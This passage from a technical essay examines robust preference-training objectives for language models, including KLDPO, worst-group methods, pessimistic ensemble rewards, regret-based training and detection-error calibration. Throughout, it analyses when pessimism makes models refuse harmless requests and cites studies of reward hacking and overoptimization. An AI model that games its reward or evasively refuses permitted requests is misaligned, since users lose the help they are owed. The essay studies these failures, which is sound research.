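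Kim and colleagues call these narrower readings cautious. The answers are not evasive, since each gives a definite rule. On clean data, the robust model won 35 per cent of comparisons and plain DPO won 55 per cent, which would fit the definition of caution as giving up quality. But with 30 per cent of preferences reversed, the robust model won 64 per cent. It's hard to see why corrupting the data would improve a model by 29 points, so neither figure is solid evidence about caution. The two chosen examples can't settle the question either.

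### Protecting the worst-off group

KLDPO finds high-loss comparisons without information about who made them. Ramesh and colleagues' group-robust method requires that information because it trains for the group with the highest loss. MaxMin-RLHF, by Chakraborty and colleagues, does something similar with rewards. Xu and colleagues describe it as learning a separate reward function for each subpopulation, then training one policy to do as well as possible for the worst-off subpopulation.

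Suppose 80 per cent of users belong to group A, where nine in ten prefer direct answers, and the rest belong to group B, where nine in ten prefer vague ones. A model trained with plain DPO on the pooled data learns a 74 per cent preference for direct answers, with an average loss of 0.41 for group A and 1.24 for group B. Minimising the worst group's loss instead gives a 50 per cent preference, which makes both losses 0.69 and leaves the policy at its reference.

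The trainer in this example knows the sizes and preferences of both groups, so ambiguity doesn't affect the choice. It is purely a value judgement that a loss to the worst-off group matters more than a larger total gain to everyone else.

Even as a fairness rule, the worst-case rule works only if the loss measures how badly off a group is. If group B in the example were instead split evenly between direct and vague answers, its average loss couldn't fall below 0.69, and it would reach that minimum only when the model learned 50 per cent. The rule would again ignore group A's strong preference, this time for the sake of a group with no overall preference. Measuring rewards instead of losses would avoid this problem, but comparisons can't measure absolute reward. They therefore can't establish which group is worse off, and the trainer would have to choose a zero point for each.

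Jian and Yang tested a group-only version of their method, equivalent to Ramesh and colleagues' method, on emotional texts sorted into six groups by similarity. They changed the mix of groups between training and testing. On a small Qwen model, accuracy for the worst group was 76.8 per cent, compared with 76.2 for plain DPO. On a small Llama model, it was 83.4 for both. When the method also allowed for changes in the prompts and labels, the Qwen figure rose to 81.7. The Wasserstein version of Xu and colleagues' method scored higher than plain DPO on the Qwen model, at 78.9, but lower on the Llama model, at 80.9. However, Jian and Yang's groups came from a clustering algorithm, so they may not have disagreed much, and training for the worst group helps little when one policy suits every group.

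## What does a worst case over rewards teach a model?

The adversary in KLDPO can only reweight comparisons that people have already made. But during reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers unlike any in those comparisons, and the reward model may give them very inaccurate scores. To guard against this, a trainer can let the adversary choose the rewards. Unlike in the ordinary KL penalty, the adversary's limits then usually depend on evidence about the reward model, such as how much several reward models disagree.

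### The effective reward

The adversary of Hahami and colleagues tilts each answer's distribution of possible rewards towards the low ones. At a price of θ per nat, the result has the same form as the value under multiplier preferences, with a single number for each answer:

effective reward = −θ · log E[exp(−r/θ)]

The effective reward is again roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2θ. The trainer uses it in place of the usual score and trains with the ordinary KL penalty.

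Suppose a user makes a harmless request, and five reward models score two possible replies. Four give a refusal 1.5 and the fifth gives it −1, while all five give a plain answer 0.9. Training on the average score favours the refusal, by 1.0 to 0.9, but training on the lowest score favours the plain answer, by 0.9 to −1. The table shows the refusal's effective reward for levels of doubt between these two extremes, with the rough formula beside it. The last column uses an optimistic version of the formula, explained below.

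| θ | Refusal, pessimistic | Mean − variance/(2θ) | Refusal, optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.30 |
| 0.2 | −0.68 | −1.50 | 1.46 |
| close to 0 | −1.00 | no lower limit | 1.50 |

The plain answer scores 0.9 in every row because the models all give it the same score. Under the pessimistic formula, it scores higher than the refusal once θ falls below about 5.5. If β is 0.1 and the reference policy gives each reply half the time, a model trained on the average score refuses 73 per cent of the time, while one trained on the pessimistic formula with θ = 1 refuses 0.3 per cent of the time.

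Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried three rules for combining an ensemble of reward models: the average, the minimum, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami and colleagues show that the average and the minimum are the two ends of the pessimistic column and that the variance rule is the rough formula. At θ = 0.2 the rough formula falls below −1, the lowest score any of the five models gave. Hahami and colleagues point out this flaw but still recommend the formula for small ensembles, because five scores are too few to estimate anything subtler than a variance, and even the variance estimate has a typical error of 71 per cent.

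The paper also sets θ equal to β for simplicity, though it notes that the two serve different purposes. At β = 0.1, an ordinary setting, the exact formula gives the refusal a score of −0.84, close to the minimum, while the rough formula gives −4. A developer who lowers β to let the policy learn more would also, perhaps unintentionally, increase the doubt.

As with multiplier objectives in general, the training signal carries no separate information about uncertainty. A refusal that gets a reward of 0.33 because the reward models' scores differ trains the policy the same way as one that all five models score at 0.33.

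### The optimistic twin

On the Bayesian reading of the KL penalty, exp(r/β) is the evidence in favour of an answer. If the reward is uncertain, the natural step is to average the evidence over the possible rewards. Converting that average back into a reward gives

β · log E[exp(r/β)]

which is the pessimistic formula with both signs reversed. Because the exponential function is convex, the result is never below the mean, so uncertainty now makes an answer more attractive. With β = 1, the refusal is worth 1.30 and beats the plain answer easily.

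With a known reward, the adversarial and Bayesian readings of the KL penalty led to the same policy. With an uncertain reward, the adversarial reading is pessimistic and the Bayesian reading is optimistic, so a developer has to choose. Hahami and colleagues call the optimistic version the Bayesian-optimal use of an uncertain reward model, provided that exp(r/β) is treated as a likelihood and robustness is not a concern. The optimism comes from treating exp(r/β) this way, which is optional. A trainer who wants the highest expected reward minus the KL penalty, and who trusts the distribution of possible rewards, should use the mean reward instead.

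### When pessimism favours evasion

For a direct answer and an evasive one, the rough formula makes the gap in effective reward

(mean of direct − mean of evasive) − (variance of direct − variance of evasive)/(2θ)

Pessimism makes the model more evasive only if the direct answer has the more uncertain reward. In the example, the refusal had the more uncertain reward, so pessimism made the model more direct. If the two replies swap scores, the averaging rule favors the direct answer and the worst-case rule favors the refusal.

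It isn't obvious which case is more common. Stock refusals use much the same words for every request, so reward models are trained on many near-copies of them and may score them more consistently than direct answers, which vary more. But whether a refusal is a good reply depends on the request, and reward models could easily give the same refusal different scores.

Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, then used each to score a correct reply to a question about who created Superman. The scores varied widely, but this doesn't show that a pessimistic objective would disfavor direct answers, because there was no refusal for comparison. Part of the variation may also be meaningless. A reward model's scores for a single prompt have no fixed zero, so all ten models could agree that this reply beats the alternatives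 and still give it different scores.

### Which answer is the uncertain one?

Comparisons determine only the differences between rewards. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) warn in *Helping or Herding?* that the minimum and median across reward models are meaningless if the models have different zero points. They add a small penalty during training that pulls the two rewards in each pair towards a sum of zero.

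This removes the arbitrary variation but requires choosing a baseline, and that choice can decide the outcome. The next table shows the same five reward models with four different baselines. In every row, four models score the refusal 0.6 higher than the plain answer, and the fifth scores the plain answer 1.9 higher than the refusal.

| What counts as zero | Refusal's scores (four models, fifth model) | Plain answer's scores (four models, fifth model) | Worst case picks |
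|---|---|---|---|
| As first given | 1.5, −1 | 0.9, 0.9 | plain answer |
| The plain answer | 0.6, −1.9 | 0, 0 | plain answer |
| The refusal | 0, 0 | −0.6, 1.9 | refusal |
| The midpoint of the two | 0.3, −0.95 | −0.3, 0.95 | plain answer |

The averaging rule scores the refusal 0.1 higher in every row, and the variance of the gap between the two replies is also the same throughout. But the comparisons don't determine which reply that variance belongs to. When the refusal is the baseline, all the uncertainty is in the plain answer's score, and pessimism favours refusing. The original scores, in which every model gave the plain answer 0.9, in effect used the plain answer as the baseline. When the midpoint between the two scores is set to zero, both replies have the same variance, so a variance penalty leaves the refusal ahead, but the minimum still favours the plain answer.

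Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, made the baseline an explicit part of their method. They describe each answer by a list of features φ and assume that its reward is a weighted sum of them. They estimate the weights w from comparisons and then score a policy by

w · (φ − v) − c · ‖φ − v‖

Here φ is the policy's average features, v is the baseline and c sets the confidence level. The last term penalizes distance from v, measured in units of uncertainty, so it is large in directions that the comparisons hardly tested. It is zero when φ equals v.

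A baseline is sometimes necessary. In one example, one answer has features (1, 1) and the other has (1, 0). Comparing them tests only the second feature, so the weight on the first remains unknown. With a baseline of zero, that unknown weight can make the penalty arbitrarily large, even though the first feature is irrelevant to the choice. Using the second answer as the baseline cancels the first feature.

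Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v, so that the comparisons cover as many alternatives as possible. This is statistically sensible, but it makes the penalty depend on which reply is most common. If that reply is a stock refusal, it carries no penalty and every direct answer carries some, whereas pessimism penalizes refusals if the most common reply is a plain answer.

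Zhu and colleagues justify pessimism with a four-answer problem in which a policy that maximizes the estimated rewards loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons are used to estimate them. The pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), where n is the number of comparisons. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) proves the same rate for a pessimistic choice among several sampled answers. Zhu and colleagues' guarantee holds for any baseline, but it is weak if the comparisons provide little information about how the best policy differs from that baseline.

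Later offline methods, which learn from a fixed set of comparisons, use other baselines. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) subtracts an average over the answers in the data and then takes the minimum over an ensemble. Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, make the rewards for each prompt sum to zero and then lower each one by a radius that is larger for rarely compared answers. With only two answers, both get the same radius, so the penalty favors neither. But suppose people compared one vague reply with each of four direct answers, ten times each, and never compared the direct answers with each other. Under their formula, each direct answer loses 2.2 times as much reward as the vague reply, because the vague reply took part in every comparison.

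The reference policy can also serve as the baseline. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) maximize the policy's advantage over the reference policy under the least favourable reward model in a set. Subtracting the reference policy's reward cancels each model's arbitrary constant. In the refusal example, suppose the reference policy answers plainly 10 per cent of the time. Four reward models score any increase in that share as a loss, and the fifth scores any decrease as a loss, so the best policy under this rule stays at 10 per cent. If the reference policy answered plainly 90 per cent of the time, the best policy would stay at 90.

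Training changes the policy only when every reward model in the set scores the change as an improvement. This rule resembles the caution axiom of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, with the reference policy as the sure option. Fisch and colleagues themselves warn that if the set is too rich, any change will score worse under some reward model, and the trained policy will be nearly identical to the reference. As with KLDPO, uncertainty then preserves whatever style the model started with.

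### Regret instead of reward

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, have the adversary maximise regret instead of minimising reward. Regret is the gap between a policy's reward and the reward of the best policy under the same reward function. Adding a constant to every reward changes both by the same amount, so regret needs no baseline. In the refusal example, always answering plainly has a regret of 0.6 under four of the models, and always refusing has a regret of 1.9 under the fifth. A policy that answers plainly with probability a has a worst-case regret of 0.6a or 1.9(1 − a), whichever is larger. The two are equal at a = 0.76, so the policy with the lowest worst-case regret answers plainly 76 per cent of the time, whichever row of the baseline table the scores come from.

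Wang and colleagues work with a single reward model, called the proxy, and let the adversary change its scores for each prompt by a total of at most δ. Under the usual worst case over value, the adversary does most damage by spending all of δ on the policy's most frequent answer. The trainer therefore maximizes

average proxy reward − δ · (highest probability of any answer)

The penalty is the same whether the most frequent answer has the highest or the lowest proxy reward. In that sense, hedging under worst-case value doesn't depend on the proxy's ranking, although the ranking still affects the first term.

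Under worst-case regret, the adversary instead raises the reward of an answer that the policy neglects, so that neglecting it becomes a costly mistake. The most dangerous answer is the one with the largest r − δ · π, where r is its proxy reward and π its probability, and the trainer maximizes

average proxy reward − largest value of (r − δ · π)

The policy hedges against the worst case by giving some probability to high-scoring answers that it would otherwise rarely produce. Leaving out low-scoring answers carries little risk, so they get little probability. The next table compares the two rules for three replies with δ = 2.

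| Reply | Proxy reward | Probability under worst-case value | Probability under worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 1 | 33% | 53% |
| Hedged answer | 0.8 | 33% | 43% |
| Refusal | 0 | 33% | 3% |

Worst-case value makes this policy refuse a third of the time, although the adversary's limits treat all three replies alike. This is a second route to evasion. The policy spreads its probability so that no single answer is worth attacking, and the refusal benefits only because it is one of the three options. (With every possible text as an option, spreading evenly would mean writing gibberish.)

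If the proxy rewards are correct, the average true reward is 0.60 under worst-case value and 0.88 under worst-case regret. Wang and colleagues prove that worst-case regret does at least as well whenever the proxy ranks the answers correctly, even if its scores are off. The theorem doesn't cover wrong rankings. If the true rewards were 0 for the direct answer and 1 for the refusal, the average would still be 0.60 under worst-case value but only 0.38 under worst-case regret.

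In practice, the method adds a bonus to the proxy reward of answers that score well but are still rare. Although the method is pessimistic, its effect on these answers is closer to that of the optimistic formula.

Wang and colleagues tested it on a half-billion-parameter Qwen model, with a larger "gold" reward model standing in for human judgement. They report each method's highest gold reward as an improvement over the starting policy. Their full method reached 1.43. GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several sampled answers to the same prompt, reached 1.27, and PPO, an older standard algorithm, reached 1.20. Worst-case value, labelled DRO in the comparison, reached 0.79. Two ensemble methods also scored below GRPO and PPO, with the average reaching 0.94 and the variance penalty 1.00.

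So maximizing worst-case value did reduce quality in this experiment. The evidence for minimizing regret is less clear. A simpler version of the regret method, which gives the whole bonus to one sampled answer, scored 1.17, slightly less than PPO. The gain over the ordinary algorithms appeared only when Wang and colleagues spread the bonus over several answers and increased δ as the policy moved away from its starting point. They also used the gold model to estimate the initial budget and tune other settings, which may have raised their method's score because the same model did the scoring.

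Gold reward is still a reward model's score. It doesn't measure how often a model refuses, how long its answers are or whether its stated probabilities are accurate. The low figure for worst-case value could come from a model that had become evasive, had learned little or wrote badly in some other way. A high figure wouldn't rule out evasion either, if the gold model gives hedged replies high scores.

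### What the ensemble experiments measured

Coste and colleagues reported much better results for pessimism in 2023. They used a reward model with seven billion parameters as the gold standard to label 46,000 pairs of answers, then trained ensembles of five reward models on those labels. In some runs they reversed a quarter of the labels. They then sampled up to 12,500 answers per prompt and kept the one the ensemble scored highest. With reversed labels, choosing answers by the ensemble's average score eventually led to lower gold-standard scores as the number of samples grew. Choosing by the minimum score, or by the average minus a penalty for variance, avoided that fall and led to final gold-standard scores about 75 per cent higher than choosing with a typical single reward model.

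With reinforcement learning, the same two rules needed a KL penalty of only 0.01 to prevent the decline. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which restricted the policy so much that performance suffered. In this setting, pessimism about the reward let the policy move further from its reference because it penalized only the answers the reward models disagreed about.

Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic. They also used five-member ensembles, and compared those whose members differed only in fine-tuning with those whose members were pretrained separately. The separately pretrained members disagreed more and worked better. When used to choose among sampled summaries of Reddit posts, a separately pretrained ensemble won 90 per cent of comparisons with the starting model, against 87.3 per cent for an ensemble that varied only in fine-tuning and 85.3 per cent for a single reward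 model. Those ensemble results used the average of the members' scores, which was usually the best or close to the best way to combine them. Taking the minimum was worse overall, though it did slightly better on the summaries with smaller reward models. Hahami and colleagues attribute such results to small or correlated ensembles, since the minimum uses only the lowest score.

Eisenstein and colleagues also found that after reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the answers contained lists, compared with 8 per cent in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. When they trained models to summarise news articles with factual accuracy as the goal, the summaries became shorter and lost many of their numbers.

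Leaving out numbers is the closest the summaries in these experiments come to evasion, since a summary without figures makes fewer claims that could be wrong. Disagreement among the reward models did not cause the omissions. A model can also learn to be vague when the reward models agree but are wrong. Here, every member of the ensemble rewarded the same shortcut, so a variance penalty would have had little effect, and taking the minimum reward would probably have left the shortcut in place.

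Fisch and colleagues addressed a shared bias by deliberately making their reward models differ. They chose training pairs so that the longer summary won between 20 and 80 per cent of the time, and trained five reward models on subsets with different length preferences. Their pessimistic ensemble did best when the training data favoured short summaries but the reward model used for evaluation tended to favour long ones. When the training data strongly favoured long summaries, imitating a single reward model worked better. So the ensemble helped most when at least one member lacked the harmful bias. The results are reward scores, so we can't tell from them whether the summaries became vaguer.

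Banerjee and Gopalan instead use disagreement to limit how far the policy may move from the reference. In the version they analyse, the limit is tighter for answers with uncertain rewards, whether the policy is making them more or less likely. A refusal that the reference gives often would therefore remain frequent if its reward were very uncertain. In a simulation with widely varying uncertainty, this policy had the same average true reward as one with an ordinary limit, 4.64, but its results varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.04 instead of 0.13. It was more reliable there, but not cautious in the sense defined earlier, because it gave up no expected quality.

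Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, argue that starting from a more conservative model can lead to more reward hacking later. They trained a Qwen model with DPO at three values of β, continued training against an ensemble of reward models, and used accuracy on school mathematics as the true reward. Their measure of reward hacking rose with β, from 31 to 43 to 146. The evidence is thin because three runs would fall in that order by chance one time in six, and the penalty in the second stage also grew with β, so the starting point was not the only difference. They explain the result by saying that a higher β makes the policy's answers less varied, but the formula in their proof implies the opposite, and the measured variety was almost identical at all three settings. The experiment also concerns distance from the reference policy rather than uncertainty about rewards.

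None of these results measures how often a model refuses. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) shows a way to get closer. It told models the penalty for a wrong answer, allowed them to abstain, and counted how often they did. The models very rarely abstained, however large the penalty was, but nobody had trained them on a worst case over rewards. To test that objective, a developer could train two policies on the same ensemble, one with the average reward and one with the effective reward, and count how often each refuses harmless requests. The developer would need to repeat the comparison with different baselines, since changing the baseline alone can turn the plain answer into a refusal.

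## How much doubt is reasonable? Calibrating by detection-error probabilities

Every robust objective described so far has a setting for the amount of doubt, and that setting can matter more than the form of the objective. Sargent defended robustness by arguing that the adversary may make only errors that would be hard to detect in the available data. A statistical test turns this limit into a value of θ.

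Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003) developed the method in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*. Economic models commonly assume that people know the true probabilities, as if they had observed the economy forever. Anderson and colleagues instead assume that people have a record of ordinary length and can doubt whatever it doesn't settle.

### Running the test

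The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a value of θ, solve the decision problem and note the adversary's worst-case distribution.
2. Simulate many datasets from the nominal distribution, each as long as the real record. For each one, compute the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data under one distribution divided by its probability under the other. Count how often the worst case fits better.
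3. Simulate from the worst case, and count how often the nominal distribution fits better.
4. Average the two error rates. The result is the detection-error probability.
5. Change θ and repeat until the average reaches a chosen level, such as 10 per cent.

With infinite θ the two distributions are identical and the test does no better than chance, so the error probability is 50 per cent. It falls as θ falls. Okubo (2018), in *On the Computation of Detection Error Probabilities under Normality Assumptions*, reports that economists have simulated 100,000 or 500,000 histories to estimate each of the two error rates, and shows that a formula gives the exact error probability in several common models.

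The direct answer from the earlier example goes wrong with probability 0.20, and at θ = 5 the adversary raises this to 0.31. Suppose the 0.20 comes from 50 past cases. The likelihood ratio favours the worst case of 0.31 if 13 or more of the 50 went wrong. It favours the wrong value 19 per cent of the time when the true chance is 0.20, and 17 per cent of the time when it is 0.31. The average error is 18 per cent, so someone with only 50 cases can hardly rule out 0.31.

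With 50 cases, θ has to fall to about 3.7 for the detection-error probability to be 10 per cent, and the adversary's chance is then 0.36. The direct answer has a value of 1.17 under the multiplier criterion, still above the hedge's 1, but only 0.92 under a KL ball of matching radius, which makes the hedge better. With 200 cases, the same error probability gives a θ of about 7 and an adversary's chance of 0.28, and the direct answer is better under both criteria. The hedge becomes better under the multiplier criterion when θ falls to 2.24. The adversary's chance is then 0.49, which a statistician with 50 cases would confuse with 0.20 only about 1 per cent of the time.

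### Levels in published work

Barillas, Hansen and Sargent (2009), in *Doubts or Variability?*, used the method to test whether moderate doubt about future consumption could explain the high returns that investors demand on shares. Risk aversion explains those returns only if investors are implausibly averse to risk. They used 235 quarters of US data and two nominal models, a random walk in which every shock to consumption is permanent and a model in which consumption drifts back to a trend. QuantEcon's lecture of the same name, which reworks the paper, calculates θ for a given error rate, and Okubo calculates the error rate at the values of θ that match the share returns. The table also includes two values from Anderson and colleagues' version of the doubtful saver, with 200 quarters of data.

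| Problem | θ | Average error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 5.98 | 10% | QuantEcon |
| Return to trend | 1.20 | 10% | QuantEcon |
| Random walk | 4.08 | 3.0% | Okubo |
| Return to trend | 0.80 | 2.8% | Okubo |
| Doubtful saver | 0.095 | 18.5% | Anderson and colleagues |
| Doubtful saver | 0.057 | 5.4% | Anderson and colleagues |

A value of θ has no meaning outside the problem it belongs to. If an economist keeps θ at 5.98 and switches from the random walk to the trend model, the detection-error probability rises from 10 per cent to 40. The adversary's penalty per nat is the same in both models, but the random walk's permanent shocks harm the consumer far more, so the adversary chooses a larger distortion there. When Barillas and colleagues held the error probability fixed instead, the two models gave almost identical asset prices. Likewise, if the payoffs in the answering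 example were ten times larger, keeping the error probability at 10 per cent would require a θ of 37 instead of 3.7.

Doubt and risk aversion can explain the same choices within one problem, but Anderson and colleagues point out that they should look different across problems. A person's risk aversion should presumably stay the same from one problem to the next, which would keep θ fixed, while a doubter's θ should change with what they can learn from the data.

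The weak point is how low the error probability has to be. QuantEcon calls 10 per cent conservative, but matching the share returns takes an error probability between 1 and 5 per cent. At 3 per cent, a statistician with the whole record would pick the right model 97 times in 100, and it's not obvious that a sensible investor should still worry. Anderson and colleagues conclude more modestly that plausible doubt explains a substantial part of the extra return on shares but not all of it. The error probabilities are also estimates. Okubo reports a standard error of 4.9 percentage points for the 2.8 per cent, because the data give such an imprecise estimate of the speed of return to trend.

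### Ten thousand comparisons

A developer can run the same calculation on preference data, and for small departures there is no need to simulate. Each comparison adds a little to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Over n comparisons the total is roughly normal, with a mean of nη in favour of the true distribution and a variance of 2nη, where η is the KL divergence per comparison. The test makes a mistake when the total has the wrong sign, so

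error ≈ Φ(−nη/√(2nη)) = Φ(−√(nη/2))

where Φ is the normal distribution function. For the 50 past cases this gives 17 per cent, close to the exact 18.

A detection-error probability of 10 per cent requires nη to be about 3.3, so with 10,000 comparisons η is about 0.0003 nats. Suppose that in every comparison 80 per cent of people prefer the direct answer, and that the policy is flexible enough for the log-odds to shrink by the factor θ/(1 + θ), as derived for KLDPO. The table gives the doubt corresponding to a 10 per cent error.

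| Comparisons | Radius (nats) | θ | Learned preference | Reduction in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.033 | 1.4 | 69% | 42% |
| 1,000 | 0.0033 | 6.1 | 77% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 0.00033 | 21 | 79% | 5% |
| 100,000 | 0.000033 | 68 | 79.7% | 1.5% |

With β = 1, the evasive model would answer directly 29 per cent of the time at θ = 21, compared with 31 per cent under plain DPO. This much doubt about a dataset of this size barely changes how evasive the model is.

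Xu and colleagues went as low as θ = 0.005. Under the same assumptions, this value removes 99.5 per cent of the log-odds, so the model learns a preference of 50.2 per cent and the evasive model still answers directly 10 per cent of the time. About 15 comparisons are enough to distinguish an 80 per cent majority from an even split with an error of 10 per cent, so by this standard θ = 0.005 would suit a developer who had collected about that many.

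The calibrated θ depends on the scale of the losses. For small departures, the radius is about the variance of the losses divided by 2θ², so the calibrated θ is the standard deviation of the losses times √n/2.6. For θ = 0.005 to be right with 10,000 comparisons, the standard deviation would have to be about 0.00013. The very weak KL penalty in those experiments could have compressed the losses, but compression on that scale could only hold very early in training, before the model has learned much. This doesn't count against KLDPO's benchmark scores, which may be good for reasons unrelated to doubt.

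### Users whom nobody has sampled

The natural reply is that Xu and colleagues were worried about a change of users, not about sampling error. With ten thousand comparisons from one country, a developer can estimate what people there prefer to within about a percentage point, but learns nothing about what people in another country prefer. Anderson and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the process that generated past data will also generate future data. If that assumption fails, a larger sample makes the developer more certain about the original users' preferences but no better informed about the new users'.

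Balter and Pelsser (2017) argue in *Quantifying Ambiguity Bounds Through Hypothetical Statistical Testing* that past data cannot guarantee robustness in the future, and that an investor who has already used the data to build the nominal model shouldn't use them again to decide how far to trust it. They instead count an alternative as plausible if a hypothetical test on future data, with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, would detect it less than 80 per cent of the time over a horizon T. This limits a constant shift to 2.48/√T standard deviations per period, or 3.08 nats over the whole horizon. That total is close to the 3.3 nats from a 10 per cent average error, so the two rules differ mainly in which observations they count.

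For a developer, the horizon could be the number of new comparisons collected before the next retraining. With 500 comparisons, the radius is 3.08/500, or about 0.006 nats, which allows an 80 per cent majority to slip to 75 per cent before anyone could be confident of noticing. This seems a sensible way to cover slow drift, but it doesn't cover a launch in a new country, because Balter and Pelsser interpret the horizon T as a period without a structural break.

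In that case, data on how much populations actually differ would help set the radius. Suppose a developer has several people in each of a dozen countries judge the same pairs of answers, and the largest gap is between 80 and 65 per cent. The divergence is 0.061 nats, nearly 200 times the radius that 10,000 comparisons from one country allow. The matching θ is about 0.8, which removes a little over half of the log-odds. So the possibility of a different population can justify a lot of doubt, although θ = 0.005 still corresponds to users who are evenly split on every pair. A dozen countries are a small sample of possible populations, and another might differ by more. Most existing datasets have only one label per pair, so they couldn't be used to make even this limited estimate.

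A developer who knows what kind of change to expect can choose a better set than a ball. In *Sets of Models and Prices of Uncertainty*, Hansen and Sargent (2016) start with particular alternatives, such as slower recovery from shocks to economic growth, and then shape the set of distributions to include them and others statistically close to them. The equivalent for preferences might be a set built around the possibility that users elsewhere want more reserved medical answers but the same directness about everything else.

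Resolving doubt about rewards is sometimes easier than calibrating it. In the refusal example, four reward models' scores imply that 65 per cent of people prefer the refusal, while the fifth's imply 13 per cent. We could ask five people and use their answers to choose between these predictions, with an average error probability of about 9 per cent. This is practical for the kinds of prompt where the reward models disagree most, though not for every prompt.

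### Chernoff entropy and chi-squared quantiles

Simulating the test is slow in complicated models, so Anderson and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the error:

average error ≤ ½ · exp(−n · C)

C is the Chernoff entropy, which measures how quickly data separate two distributions. With two outcomes it is close to −log of Σ √(p(s) · q(s)), and for small departures it is about a quarter of the KL divergence. The limit on the error is easy to compute but loose. For probabilities of 0.20 and 0.31 with 50 cases, it gives 33 per cent, while the true error is 18 per cent. A developer who treated the limit as the error and set it to 10 per cent would get a radius twice as large as intended and a true error below 4 per cent.

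Ben-Tal and colleagues proposed a different rule in 2013, which Balter and Pelsser summarise. They make the ball a confidence region that contains the true distribution with, say, 95 per cent probability. In a large sample of n observations, 2n times the divergence between the observed and true proportions follows a chi-squared distribution, so the radius is a chi-squared quantile divided by 2n. For a single preference rate and 10,000 comparisons, the radius is 3.84/20,000, or about 0.0002 nats, slightly smaller than the radius from the detection rule.

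If the comparisons instead cover 1,000 prompts, with ten for each, and every prompt has its own rate, the quantile rises to about 1,075 and the radius to 0.054. An adversary that spreads this divergence evenly across the prompts can lower 80 per cent majorities to 66 per cent. The larger radius makes sense for any one prompt, because ten comparisons provide little information about its rate. But the ball also allows the adversary to lower every majority at once, and a statistician with all 10,000 comparisons would immediately detect a uniform fall from 80 to 66 per cent. A confidence region for many unknown rates therefore includes some distributions that are clearly inconsistent with the data. The detection test has the opposite bias, since it is designed for a statistician who already knows which single alternative to look for.

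### Tuning, and budgets that follow the policy

The simplest rule is to train with several values of θ and keep the one that scores best on a benchmark. But if the benchmark resembles the training data, a low θ can score best because it prevents overfitting, and the chosen value then has little to do with how much the developer should distrust the data. If the benchmark comes from a different population, the developer already has evidence about that population and might do better to train on some of it.

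Wang and colleagues combine tuning with a measurement. The initial budget for their regret method comes from the gap between the proxy's scores and a stronger reward model's scores for the starting policy's answers. The growth of the budget during training follows a simple rule:

budget = initial budget + a · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The second term comes from an inequality that holds for every positive λ:

average reward error under π ≤ (1/λ) · [KL(π ‖ π₀) + log E₀ exp(λ · error)]

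E₀ is the average over the reference policy's answers. The last term doesn't change as the policy changes, so Wang and colleagues treat it as a constant and use the KL divergence as a proxy for the growth in error. This puts more doubt where the reward model has seen less, which a fixed radius cannot do. It gives little guidance on how much doubt is right, because the constant is unknown and they chose the value of a by tuning (10 in their main results). If the errors are heavy-tailed, as in Kwa and colleagues' example, the last term is infinite and the inequality sets no limit.

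Measuring the gap between two reward models is the most direct of these rules, since it estimates the error the developer is worried about. But it requires a better reward model than the one used in training, and a developer who had one would normally train on it.

### Hard to detect, or reasonable to fear?

Anderson and colleagues call their test "by design too simple". It compares two models that are equally likely at the outset, treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, and forces a choice after a fixed amount of data. The assumption of equal odds matters most. If exactly 80 per cent of 10,000 people chose the direct answer, the adversary's 79 per cent is about 26 times less probable than the nominal 80 as an explanation of the data, yet the calibrated adversary still uses it. Failing to rule something out is a weak reason to plan around it. Hansen and Sargent open their 2016 paper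 with a stricter test from the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1952 called a worst-case solution reasonable "if and only if the least favorable initial distribution is reasonable" given what one believes. A developer can apply Good's test by checking whether the worst case is believable. A worst case in which users are evenly split on everything would fail, because few people would believe it.

Detectability also doesn't measure how much the protection gives up on average. With 50 past cases and a 10 per cent error, using the KL ball led to hedging. Hedging loses 0.4 on average if the chance of failure really is 0.20, and gains only 0.08 if it is 0.36. Anderson and colleagues suggest looking at losses in utility as another check on robustness.

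The most serious objection concerns errors that more data would never reveal. Suppose the people who compare answers consistently prefer a confident tone, but users would prefer accuracy if they could check the facts. The comparisons look the same whether or not the preference for confidence reflects real quality, so the detection error stays at 50 per cent even after a million comparisons, however large the gap between the labels and what users need. A strict reading of the rule would permit unlimited doubt about such a bias, while a ball around the observed comparisons, with its radius set by the sample size, permits almost none. The developer has to look for the bias by other means, such as having experts check a sample of the preferred answers.

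## Are ambiguity-averse agents inconsistent, and would a trained model be?

Calibration sets how much an agent doubts at the start of a decision, but evidence often arrives partway through. Sims complained that worst-case rules can lead to inconsistent choices, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, make a similar criticism of the whole field. They argue that if Ellsberg's choices are rational, then so is letting sunk costs affect decisions or turning down free information, both of which most economists would call absurd. If they are right and robust training passes on ambiguity aversion, a trained model might abandon its plans halfway through a task or avoid checking facts.

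### An urn with 120 balls

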